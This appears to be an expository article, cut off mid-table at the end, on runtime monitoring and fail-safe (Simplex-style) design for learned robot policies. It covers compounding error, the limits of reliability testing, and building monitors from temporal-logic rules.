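# Runtime monitoring and fail-safe design for learned robot policies

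## Learned robot policies and the parts of a monitored system

Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it operates to detect that it has broken a stated condition or is likely to fail. The practice is much older than robot learning. A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that has stopped responding, is a simple example. Monitoring matters more in robotics now because many robots run on controllers trained on data rather than built from a designer's equations, and engineers can seldom prove such a controller safe before the robot starts work. They therefore monitor the controller as it runs and keep a simpler one ready to stop the robot or bring it to some other harmless condition. Such designs are generally called runtime assurance.

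### Learned policies

A learned policy is a trained controller that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Its input is typically a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and its output is a movement command, such as a new position for the gripper. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy, from start to success or failure.

Many policies for robot arms come from imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task by remote control, and training fits the policy to the recordings. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes as ordinary supervised learning. It splits the demonstrations into pairs of an observation o_t and the person's action a_t, and selects the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a_t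 | o_t) over all pairs. This sum measures how closely the policy matches the person's actions at each step, but has no term for finishing the task or keeping clear of people.

Reinforcement learning instead uses a numerical reward. The robot, often a simulated one, tries actions, and training makes those that led to high reward more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning as a second stage after imitation. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a real arm picked a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate in 32 of 50 attempts after imitation alone, and in 42 of 50 after further training against a learned reward. In each set, 25 attempts took place outside the training conditions. Successes there rose from 8 to 17, so about one in three of those attempts still failed.

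A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a large neural network already trained on images and text from the internet. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Colosseum V2* that the vision and language parts of these models rest on internet-scale data, while their behaviour depends on far fewer robot recordings. OpenVLA, a well-known open model, was trained on more than 900,000 demonstrations, and even policies trained at that scale remain sensitive to camera position and scene layout. A VLA may recognise a new object and interpret the instruction correctly, but still fail to carry it out.

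### Compounding error and action chunks

Unlike an image classifier's prediction, a robot's action changes its next observation, so small deviations can grow over a rollout. This growth is called compounding error. For example, if a gripper ends up slightly to the left of where the demonstrator would have put it, the next camera image differs slightly from the demonstrations, and the policy's next action is likely to be a little worse, which widens the gap.

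Lazzati and colleagues analyse how fast the deviation can grow. They assume that a change in the robot's state or action shifts the next state by no more than the same amount, and that a change in state shifts the policy's action by no more than the same amount. Suppose the robot is a distance d from the demonstrator's path, and the policy's action would be off by ε even on that path. The action can then be off by d + ε, and the next deviation can reach d + (d + ε), or 2d + ε. Starting from zero, this gives ε, 3ε, 7ε and, after ten steps, 1,023ε. They prove that in some environments the loss of performance over H steps grows in proportion to 2^H · ε. This is a worst case, and for robots whose commands are target positions that the arm reaches accurately, their estimate is nearer to H² · ε, which grows much more slowly, but still faster than the length of the task.

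Nearly all current large policies use action chunks, partly for this reason. An action chunk is a sequence of actions that the policy predicts from a single observation. The robot carries out all or part of it before the policy computes a new one. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, Lazzati and colleagues measured success rates of 68.9% for policies that predicted one action at a time and 89.2% for policies that used chunks. They attribute the difference to the later actions in a chunk being based on an older observation, from when the robot had drifted less. Policies that issued one action per step, but based it on an observation several steps old, did even better on these tasks, at 94.0%. In the worst-case analysis, executing k actions per chunk reduces the growth factor from 2^H to (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps with ten actions per chunk, that is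 121 instead of about a million, provided the policy predicts the whole chunk accurately.

Chunks can make a robot less safe because new camera images do not affect its motion until the current chunk ends. At ten actions a second, a chunk of ten lasts a full second, and a person can step into the robot's way in that time. A monitor that runs only when the policy produces a new chunk would be just as late, so it has to run at every control cycle.

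Collecting more demonstrations of the same type has limited benefit, since people who perform a task well rarely record how to recover from mistakes. In tests on real robots, *Where Success Breaks* (2026) found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA, by only 2.2 percentage points in conditions absent from training. An older remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the poor states that the learner reaches. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues from theory that adding noise to the expert's actions is enough, because the recordings then contain small deviations and their corrections. Both methods cover states near the demonstrated path, but neither can cover everything a robot may meet in a building full of people.

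### Outside the training conditions

Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions in a policy's training data and those the robot meets in use. Compounding error causes it by leading the robot into unfamiliar states. External changes, such as a moved camera or a dirty lens, also cause it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, measured the effect on GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's openly released VLA, in simulated kitchens. They used a version of the model trained for the same family of household tasks as the test. Of 16 candidate tasks, only four reached the entry bar of 12 successes in 20 undisturbed rollouts. On those four, the researchers repeated the same 80 starting situations under twelve disturbances, changing one factor at a time and keeping everything else identical, down to the policy's random seed. Undisturbed, the policy succeeded in 73.8% of rollouts. The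 success rates under disturbance follow from the paired outcomes that Wang and colleagues report:

| Disturbance (mild, medium, strong) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dimmed to 80%, 60%, 40% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| Outside camera turned by up to 2°, 6°, 10° | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Robot's starting position shifted, typically by 2, 5, 10 cm, with a slight rotation | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
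| Camera images blurred | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0% |

Dimming the light by more than half made no measurable difference, but under strong blur, all 59 rollouts that had succeeded with sharp images failed before the first subgoal. Turning the camera by up to 2° left the success rate unchanged, although four of the 80 rollouts changed from success to failure and four from failure to success. These results complicate monitor design, because an unfamiliar image does not mean that the policy will fail, and a disturbance that looks harmless on average can still change the outcome of a particular run.

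The experiment covers one model in simulation, on four tasks chosen because the model did well on them, but tests with real robots show the same unevenness. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), a policy succeeded in 86.67% of rollouts under matching conditions. Its success rate fell to 51.67% with a changed camera view and 50.00% with reworded instructions, but only to 80.00% with a changed background.

### Faults, errors, failures and harm

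Dependability engineering, the study of how systems break down, distinguishes three stages of a breakdown, called fault, error and failure. Suppose that a learned policy drives a cart through a warehouse and dust settles on the camera lens. The dust is a fault, meaning a defect or outside event that can cause an error. An error is a wrong internal state, such as when the dust makes the software register an aisle as empty while a person is standing in it. If the cart then drives on towards the person, that is a failure, meaning behaviour that departs from what the system ought to do. A fault does not always lead to a failure. If the aisle really is empty, the dust does not affect the delivery.

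In a learned policy the fault may be a gap in the training data, such as the absence of any recording with a crouching worker. No inspector can find it by reading the program, because it does not sit in any line of code. A monitor therefore looks for errors, or for the first signs of a failure, whatever the fault behind them. (In "compounding error" the word has its statistical meaning, the distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.)

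A robot can also fail at its task without causing harm, as when a cart stalls in an empty aisle, or complete its task and still injure someone, as when a cart brushes against a worker but delivers its load on time. The success rates above count only completed tasks, so they are evidence about reliability but give little direct evidence about safety. How fast a monitor must be also depends on whether a failure could cause harm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) separates erratic behaviour, which can drive the robot into its surroundings and calls for quick detection, from a lack of progress, where the robot stalls or drifts and immediate intervention is unnecessary. For a cart on the floor, standing still is usually a safe state, a condition in which it can stay after a failure without causing harm. A drone in the air has no safe state that is as easy to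 reach. This is why some machines need a fail-operational design, which keeps an essential function going, while others need only a fail-safe one.

### Checking before and during operation

Checking before deployment has to cover all the runs that might occur. A mathematical proof could do this in principle, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that formal verification has severe scalability limits on large neural networks, and that even specifying what such a network should do is hard. Testing is the practical alternative, but it is slow on real hardware. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that published evaluations usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. Even 15 successes in 15 trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence,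 with a true failure rate of 18%. Liao and colleagues ran more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks to map how performance varied with just the object's position, the table's height and the camera viewpoint.

Zheng and colleagues stress that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the complete system behaves correctly or fails safely when conditions change.

Checking during operation is a narrower job because a runtime monitor considers only the run in progress and does not need a list of all the situations that could arise. However, the robot is already moving, so even a correct warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act.

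A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning or intervention on a run that would have gone well. A missed failure is one that the monitor did not report, or reported too late to prevent harm. Many monitors compute a score and raise a warning when it passes a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. If a cart stops for every shadow, its operators will soon take it out of service or switch the monitor off.

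The clause about lateness matters when reading research results. Agia counts a detection as correct if the monitor raises a warning at any point in a rollout that fails, and reports the detection time separately. A warning at the instant a glass hits the floor therefore counts as a correct detection, although for safety purposes it is a missed failure. False alarms are difficult to count in service because once the robot has stopped, nobody can observe how the run would have ended. Testers avoid this problem by letting the policy finish its rollouts while the monitor only records its warnings.

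### The basic arrangement

A monitored robot has six parts, which run in a cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings. The learned policy turns the measurements into a proposed action, or takes the next action from its current chunk. The runtime monitor, a separate program, reads the measurements, the proposed action or both, and reports whether a stated condition holds or a failure is likely. A backup controller, much simpler than the policy, has its own command ready, often just to brake. The decision logic uses the monitor's report to choose between the proposed action and the backup command, and the actuators (the motors and brakes) carry out the one chosen.

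Zheng and colleagues describe the same pattern, a monitored high-performance learned controller with a verified safe backup, as a form of the Simplex architecture, a standard design for switching between a complex controller and a simple one. In a variant, a safety filter changes the policy's action as little as needed instead of replacing it. Both designs move the task of proving safety from the policy, which may contain millions or billions of trained parameters that nobody can check one by one, to the monitor, the decision logic and the backup controller, which can be small enough to analyse thoroughly. The robot's safety then depends on those parts, on the sensors that feed them, and on whether the switch comes early enough.

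The warehouse cart is simple enough to illustrate this with numbers. A learned policy controls its steering and speed as it carries goods along a straight aisle toward a person standing there.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest speed | 2 m/s |
| Deceleration when braking | 2 m/s² |
| Control cycle | 0.1 s |
| Delay between the brake command and the start of braking | 0.2 s |
| Smallest permitted distance to a standing person | 0.5 m |

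The sensors supply the cart's speed and its distance to the person once per control cycle, so the monitor's information can be up to 0.1 s old. The backup controller applies the brakes until the cart stops. The cart begins to slow 0.2 s after the command.

The requirement that the cart always stay at least 0.5 m from the person is a property, meaning a precise statement about the system's behaviour over time that is true or false of a given run. Any state in which the cart is closer than that is forbidden. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can still avoid every forbidden state from there, which is a stricter condition than the property. For example, a cart that is 0.6 m away and approaching at full speed has not yet violated the property, but braking can no longer prevent the violation. The monitor therefore has to judge distance and speed together while the cart still has room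 to stop.

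## The argument for verifying how a system fails

The engineers behind the warehouse cart do not need to prove that its policy always delivers the load. If they can show that the cart brakes in time whenever the policy drives it toward someone, the policy may fail in ways that nobody foresaw and the person is still unharmed. The same reasoning applies to learned policies in general. It has five premises:

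1. Nobody can show in advance, to the confidence required, that the learned policy will succeed.
2. Designers can state the harms to exclude, and a monitor can check for them during operation.
3. Wherever the designers let the policy act, a way to safety remains.
4. The monitor detects trouble in time.
5. The monitor and the backup controller do not fail together with the policy.

Therefore harm is bounded however the policy behaves.

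"Bounded" means that the stated harms do not occur and the only remaining downside comes from intervening, such as a late delivery. The premise about success explains why engineers need the argument. The conclusion depends on the other four premises, any of which can be false for a particular robot.

### The limits of testing

Civil aviation has the best-known target for very rare failures, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not find this excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

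They then calculate how much failure-free operation would justify belief in such a rate. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate and that the tester starts with no knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. For an even chance of 10^9 failure-free hours, the tester must first see 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A tester who already has strong grounds for confidence needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those grounds rather than the test.

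Running many copies at once shortens the wait. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), take a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission, so that on average it fails once in 10^10 hours. They calculate how long a test would run before the first failure:

| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
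| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Cost rarely allows more than ten copies of the systems Littlewood and Strigini have in mind. Robots are cheaper, and few of them need a target as strict as aviation's, but the difficulty remains at lower targets. Suppose an operator plans to run 1,000 carts for 4,000 hours a year each, and wants an even chance of ten years without a serious injury. The fleet will run for 40 million hours in that time, and by Littlewood and Strigini's formula the operator would first have to test it for the same number of hours without an injury.

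Repairs weaken the evidence further, since each one may introduce a new fault, and only more failure-free running can restore confidence. Retraining a policy after an incident may change millions of parameters, so the hours logged by the old version become weak evidence about the new one. Progress also slows as a system improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate.

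A developer might instead appeal to a training method's clean record. If all ten policies trained with the method have been safe enough, and the developer knows nothing else about the method, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next policy will not be safe enough.

Simulation has made longer tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges the results. With a robot, testers must also ask whether the simulated friction, lighting and people resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it.

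### Why proof does not fill the gap

Researchers can already prove some neural networks safe without relying on the number of tests run. Zheng and colleagues cite an emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers verified the safety of the controller together with a mathematical model of the vehicle. The result holds only for the specified range of inputs and while the model is accurate.

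Apart from their size, large policies such as VLAs are hard to verify because nobody can precisely define the range of images and free-form instructions they receive. To prove that the cart's policy never drives at a person, someone would first have to define mathematically which images show a person, and the lack of such a definition is a main reason for training a network. Many dangerous failures also arise between components, for example when a sound plan uses an outdated position, and a proof about the network alone would not rule them out.

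Littlewood and Strigini observe that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its environment, not the product in the real world. Better tools would not change this. A proof that the cart stops in time at a deceleration of 2 m/s² does not show that it will stop in time on a wet floor where the brakes achieve half that. Proofs about the backup controller have the same limitation, but braking depends on a few physical quantities that engineers can measure.

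*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) states that testing alone is insufficient where very high confidence is required, so engineers also need a thorough understanding of how the critical components work inside. The first version of the report, from 2024, noted that dependability engineers consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning. If they are right, a robot's safety should not depend on its learned policy.

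### Sha's sorting example

The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses a sorting program to show how a system can depend on an unverified component for speed without depending on it for correctness. The critical requirement is that the list comes out in the right order, while speed is merely desirable. The programmer has a complicated fast sort that nobody has verified and a bubble sort, a simple and slow method, that somebody has. Sha combines them as follows:

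1. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in the fast sort cannot corrupt the bubble sort.
2. The fast sort can rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not change, add or delete them.
3. When the fast sort finishes, the same component goes through the list once and checks that no item is larger than the next.
4. A timer, set to the promised speed of the fast sort, runs from the start. If the time runs out or the check fails, the bubble sort sorts the items.

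Suppose the input is 4, 1, 3 and the fast sort returns 1, 4, 3. The check finds that 4 is larger than 3, and the bubble sort then produces 1, 3, 4. The restriction in the second step is essential because, without it, a faulty program could return 1, 1, 3, which is in order but does not contain the same numbers as the input.

The check also takes much less computation than sorting. For 1,000 items it takes 999 comparisons, while a bubble sort can take 499,500. In the worst case, the user waits for the timer, the check and the bubble sort, but always receives a correct list. This holds for any fast sort and, as Sha notes, even for a human sorting by hand.

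*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, presents the example as an exam. A student called Joe is sure he can write bubble sort correctly but has only a 50% chance of getting quicksort, a faster method, right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Joe is equally likely to get an A or an F if he submits only quicksort, whereas he is certain to get a B with only bubble sort. If he submits both programs with a check, he will get an A or a B, provided he writes the check correctly.

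### From sorted lists to robot commands

Such a check is rarely possible for a robot's commands. Whether a cart should steer three degrees to the left depends on where it is going and what happens next, so no quick test can settle it. The command also has effects that software cannot undo, so the backup controller has to start from wherever the policy has left the robot, while the bubble sort can always start again with the same items.

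Sha therefore has the monitor check whether a command keeps the system within the stability margin, which is easier than checking whether the command is correct. The stability margin is the region in which the simple controller can keep the system stable. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside that region and allows the rest, even without knowing whether they are correct. For robots in general, this means that the next state must be recoverable. A cart that turns into the wrong aisle is making a mistake, but the monitor doesn't need to intervene while the cart can still brake for anyone in its path.

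This rule is enough to protect the system for a whole run. Suppose the cart starts in a recoverable state. In each control cycle, the monitor either accepts a command that leads to another recoverable state or hands over to the backup controller. By definition, the backup can avoid every forbidden state from a recoverable one, so the state after one cycle of braking is also recoverable. Every later state is therefore recoverable, and the cart never reaches a forbidden one. This holds however the policy chooses its commands, as long as the measurement of the present state is accurate and the prediction of the next is sound.

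Sha finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one can stabilise it. Confidence in the secondary controller came largely from its control laws having been in service for more than 25 years, a type of evidence that no newly trained policy can have.

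### How the argument changes the evidence needed

Sensors and brakes on a real robot sometimes fail, so the rate of harm is low but not zero. It equals the rate at which the policy creates dangerous situations multiplied by the probability that the protection (the monitor and the backup together) fails in such a situation.

Suppose the cart's policy needs stopping once in 100 hours and the protection fails once in 100,000 such situations. Harm then occurs once in 10 million hours. Testers would need about 30 million hours without harm to demonstrate that figure directly with 95% confidence, or more than 3,000 years with a single cart. They would need about 300,000 staged emergencies without a failure to demonstrate the protection's failure probability. At one a minute, that takes seven months on one test track, or three weeks on ten.

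The saving is real only if the staged emergencies resemble those the policy causes. If dust on a shared lens both misleads the policy and hides the person from the monitor, the protection fails when it is needed, and the calculation is far too optimistic.

Designers therefore have to decide where to permit machine learning. In an example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), one sensor uses machine learning. The guards, which detect a possible departure from the permitted operating range, do not, because learned components could make the guards' behaviour unverifiable. The learned sensor remains a weak point. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby note that an autonomous vehicle builds its picture of the world through learned perception, whose accuracy nobody can assure from a dependability perspective. A monitor that uses the same picture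 will share its mistakes. For the cart, a laser scanner would avoid part of this problem because it measures the distance to an obstacle without having to recognise the obstacle as a person.

Another partial remedy is to make the perception software report its own uncertainty. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory where model cars had been colliding. Crenshaw changed the vision system to report its confidence in each car's position, so that a car could stop when its position was unclear. In trials, the system then reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. This was a clear improvement for model cars, but it is many orders of magnitude short of the reliability levels discussed above.

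### Who holds the principle today

Aviation researchers made a similar argument before learned policies existed. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computers, proposes that engineers design a system from the start so that they can rigorously validate it. It quotes a British Civil Aviation Authority official who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

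Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply the idea to machine learning in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They observe that attention tends to shift from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and call this the opposite of what is required. Zheng and colleagues take a similar position in their 2026 research agenda. They would use formal proof mainly on parts whose correctness engineers can state and check, and use tests to set the thresholds at which a monitor intervenes. They stress that these thresholds are not formal guarantees, so their premise about timely detection rests partly on experiment.

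Some practitioners share this view. In the interviews reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant's advice was to "box it in and prove it". Another, from the telecommunications industry, wanted separate AI systems to generate a program and its guardrails, for the same reason that companies do not let developers test their own code. A third thought that assurance methods were two to four steps behind deployment. These are engineers' opinions and do not show how well the approach works.

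### Objections

Verifying how a robot fails limits harm but does not ensure that the robot does its job, since a robot that never moves is harmless but useless. Usefulness is far easier to test than safety. About 100 trials are enough to estimate a success rate near 90% to within six percentage points, whereas no practical number of trials can reveal a failure rate of one in 10^9 hours. Engineers can therefore test performance and use proof for the parts that prevent harm. They need to measure success with the monitor switched on, because otherwise the success rate and the safety record would apply to different systems.

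The backup can also perform part of the system's task. Sha's backup, a bubble sort, still delivers a sorted list. Crenshaw describes a model submarine whose simple controller performed poorly but still had to hold the capsule at the depth set by the last valid command.

In surgery or patient lifting, failing at the task can itself harm the patient. A lifting robot that stops with a patient halfway out of bed has not reached a safe state, so the argument applies to it only if the designers provide a safer way to fail, such as a mechanism that lowers the patient slowly even without power. Interruption is acceptable in some other medical cases. Sha discusses an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after an operation and must stay safe even if they ask for too much. A dose limit can prevent a lethal overdose but leave some pain untreated, which is a lesser harm.

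When a task cannot be interrupted safely, the robot must perform the task itself reliably. The required reliability may be lower than in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 1993 that human surgery is quite failure-prone, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients. Clinical trials can test that claim because it compares the robot with a surgeon and does not require a failure rate close to zero. However, this argument differs from the one above, and it does not limit what the robot might do in a particular operation.

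The hardest objection to answer concerns harms that depend on meaning. A household robot that puts a metal bowl in a microwave may start a fire without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance. A monitor for this hazard would have to identify what the bowl is made of. Crenshaw accepts that Simplex can protect only properties that a system can monitor, and only against faults that its developers anticipated.

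Designers can sometimes substitute a rule that a simple device can check, such as allowing the robot to heat only containers with a particular electronic tag, which the monitor reads. This excludes metal bowls as long as nobody tags one, but it also excludes every suitable dish without a tag. Without such a rule, the monitor needs a second learned model to recognise metal. That model may prevent many fires, and testers can measure how often it errs on ordinary kitchenware, but they cannot show that its failures are extremely rare, any more than they can for the policy itself.

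## Monitors that check written rules

A monitor can enforce a rule such as "stay at least 0.5 m from people" only if the rule is in a form that a program can evaluate while the robot is still moving. Some rules that sound reasonable in English cannot be evaluated this way. Researchers in runtime verification, a field of computer science, have worked out how to turn a written rule into a monitor automatically and how to tell in advance whether that monitor could ever reach a verdict.

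Monitors that check written rules suit learned policies because they can be used without knowing how the policy works. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) contrasts such monitors, which don't need a complete model of the system, with model checking, which searches one for any execution that breaks a rule.

### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace records a run as a sequence of states, one for each time step. Each state needs to contain only the facts that the rule mentions. For a rule about the latch that holds the cart's load, those facts are whether the latch is closed and whether the cart is driving. While the cart is working, the monitor has only the beginning of the trace, called a prefix, and the run could continue in many ways.

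Some rules forbid an event, such as the cart coming closer than 0.5 m to a person. A single reading of 0.4 m means the cart has broken the rule, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. Such rules are called safety properties. Every trace that violates a safety property has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. The term doesn't only cover rules that prevent harm, so "the cart never enters aisle 7" is a safety property even if aisle 7 is harmless.

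A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the cart reaches the loading bay. No observation during the run can refute this rule, because some continuation would still satisfy it. Even a cart that has stood still for an hour might set off again. An observation can confirm the rule, though, since it stays satisfied once the cart arrives. Bauer and colleagues call a property co-safety if a finite prefix can confirm it in this way.

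Adding a deadline makes the rule refutable. If the cart has to reach the bay within 60 seconds and the control cycle is 0.1 s, the monitor can report a violation after 600 steps without an arrival. The drawback is that someone has to choose the deadline. A cart that waits for a person to clear the aisle may arrive after 61 seconds and cause a false alarm, while one that stalls in the first second goes unreported for almost a minute. Ordinary temporal logic counts steps rather than seconds, so *Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, extends their method to a logic with explicit timing.

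### From a formula to a monitor

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for rules about the order of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977. It combines the usual "not", "and" and "or" with a few operators that refer to time:

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later step | The cart keeps its distance |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | The cart reaches the bay |
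| X p | p holds at the next step | The brakes engage one step from now |
| p U q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | The cart stands still until the latch closes |

Pnueli defined LTL for infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite prefix. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: true if every possible continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. Without the undecided verdict, a monitor would have to report "the cart eventually reaches the bay" as false one second into a delivery, although nothing has gone wrong. The true and false verdicts are final, so the monitor can stop as soon as it reaches either.

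The latch rule shows how a formula becomes a program. The cart must not drive until the latch has closed, or in LTL, (not driving) U latched. It has the same form as an example by Bauer and colleagues in which a program must not start parallel tasks before it has finished initialising. The construction uses finite-state automata, which are simple machines that read a trace one step at a time and move between a fixed number of states:

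1. A translator produces one automaton that accepts the infinite traces satisfying the rule and another that accepts those violating it.
2. The monitor generator discards every state from which no acceptable continuation exists.
3. Both automata then read the same prefix. If the automaton for the rule has nowhere left to go, no continuation can satisfy the rule and the verdict is false. If the automaton for violations has nowhere left to go, the verdict is true. While both can continue, it is undecided.
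4. The generator merges the two into a single machine and removes redundant states.

For the latch rule, three states remain. The table lists the next verdict for each current verdict and each possible observation:

| Current verdict | Latch open, cart still | Latch open, cart driving | Latch closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (start) | Undecided | False | True |
| False | False | False | False |
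| True | True | True | True |

If the cart stands still with an open latch for three steps and then drives off, the verdict changes from undecided to false at the fourth step. The monitor only has to store its current state and look up one table entry in each control cycle. If the latch never closes and the cart never moves, the verdict stays undecided. That run breaks the rule, since U requires the latch to close at some point, but after any finite number of steps the latch could still close later.

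In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but monitors for practical rules seem to be much smaller. Bauer and colleagues tried their generator on 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of real specifications, and the useful monitors had about as many states as their formulas had symbols. A monitor can instead rewrite the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For the latch rule, the formula stays the same while the cart waits, then becomes "true" if the latch closes or "false" if the cart drives off too early. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) proves this technique correct for the three-valued logic, using software that checks every step of the proof.

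Only 54 of the 97 formulas produced a useful monitor. For the other 43, the generator returned a machine with a single state whose verdict was permanently undecided. A property is monitorable if every prefix has some continuation that would make the verdict true or false. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are some others. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives an example of a non-monitorable property, which is that a drone reaches its destination and leaves it infinitely often.

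A more realistic rule, "whenever someone presses the call button, the cart eventually comes," has the same defect, because after any finite run the cart might still answer every call or might ignore the next one forever. Requiring the cart to come within 30 seconds of each call makes the rule monitorable. Engineers should test for this defect before deployment, because a monitor that can never report a violation looks the same as one that has found no violations.

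### The robustness value

A monitor returns false for the distance rule only once the cart is already too close, and until then it gives every run the same undecided verdict. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides more detail. It applies the temporal operators to measured quantities and allows time limits in seconds, so F[0,60] p means that p holds at some point in the next 60 seconds. Each basic condition compares a number with zero. For the distance rule, the number is h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres, and the condition holds if h is at least zero.

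The robustness value of a run measures how comfortably it satisfies a rule. Suppose the cart's sensor reports the following distances as it approaches a person:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| h (m) | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For an "always" rule, the robustness value is the smallest h in the run, here 0.3 m. The value is positive, so the readings satisfy the rule, and every distance could have been up to 0.3 m shorter without breaking it. If the next reading were 0.4 m, the value would drop to −0.1 m, a violation that no later reading could undo. The value of an unfinished run is therefore an upper limit on its final value, and the three-valued verdict after five readings is still undecided.

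An "eventually" rule uses the largest value instead of the smallest, "and" uses the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. If the cart has to come within 0.2 m of the loading bay by the deadline but gets no closer than 1.5 m, the value is −1.3 m. When a rule combines a distance with a speed, which number is smaller depends on the units, so engineers have to scale them for the result to be useful.

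The distance rule leaves out speed, so its value can be positive even when the cart's state is unrecoverable. At 2 m/s, the cart would cover the remaining 0.3 m before its brakes began to act.

### Judging forecast trajectories

The monitors of Bauer and colleagues report a violation as soon as no logically possible continuation of the run could satisfy the rule. Some of these continuations are physically impossible, such as a cart stopping instantly, so considering them can delay the report. A predictive monitor narrows the possibilities by forecasting the rest of the run and checking the rule on the forecast. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) contrasts predictive monitors with retrospective ones, which use only past measurements.

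The simplest forecast assumes that everything keeps moving at its present velocity. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses this forecast to check whether a drone stays well clear of other aircraft. If s is the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone and v is its relative velocity, the two are closest after t = −(s · v)/(v · v) seconds. For an aircraft 100 m ahead and 5 m to the side that approaches at 10 m/s, t is 10 seconds, and the two will then be 5 m apart. If the rule forbids, say, a closest approach of less than 20 m within the next 15 seconds, its horizontal part is already broken while the aircraft are 100 m apart. The monitor raises an alarm if a similar test on altitude also fails.

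Assuming constant velocity gives a poor forecast for a person who may turn round, or for a policy that steers in response to what it sees. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict the rest of the observed trajectory, then allow for its errors. For each of a set of calibration runs not used in training, they subtract the actual robustness value from the forecast one, so a positive difference means the forecast was too optimistic. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, then gives a margin C that a new run's difference will exceed with a probability no higher than a limit the user sets, such as 5%. With 200 calibration runs and a limit of 5%, C is the 191st smallest difference. If that were 0.2 m for the cart, the monitor would clear a run only when the forecast robustness was above 0.2 m.

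They tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds, and on a simulated car with two different neural-network controllers that had to keep to its lane through a long bend. One of the car's rules allowed it to drift, provided that within five seconds it returned to the middle of the lane and stayed there for five more. Each test used 100 new runs:

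| System and rule | Forecast error within the margin | No clearance followed by a violation |
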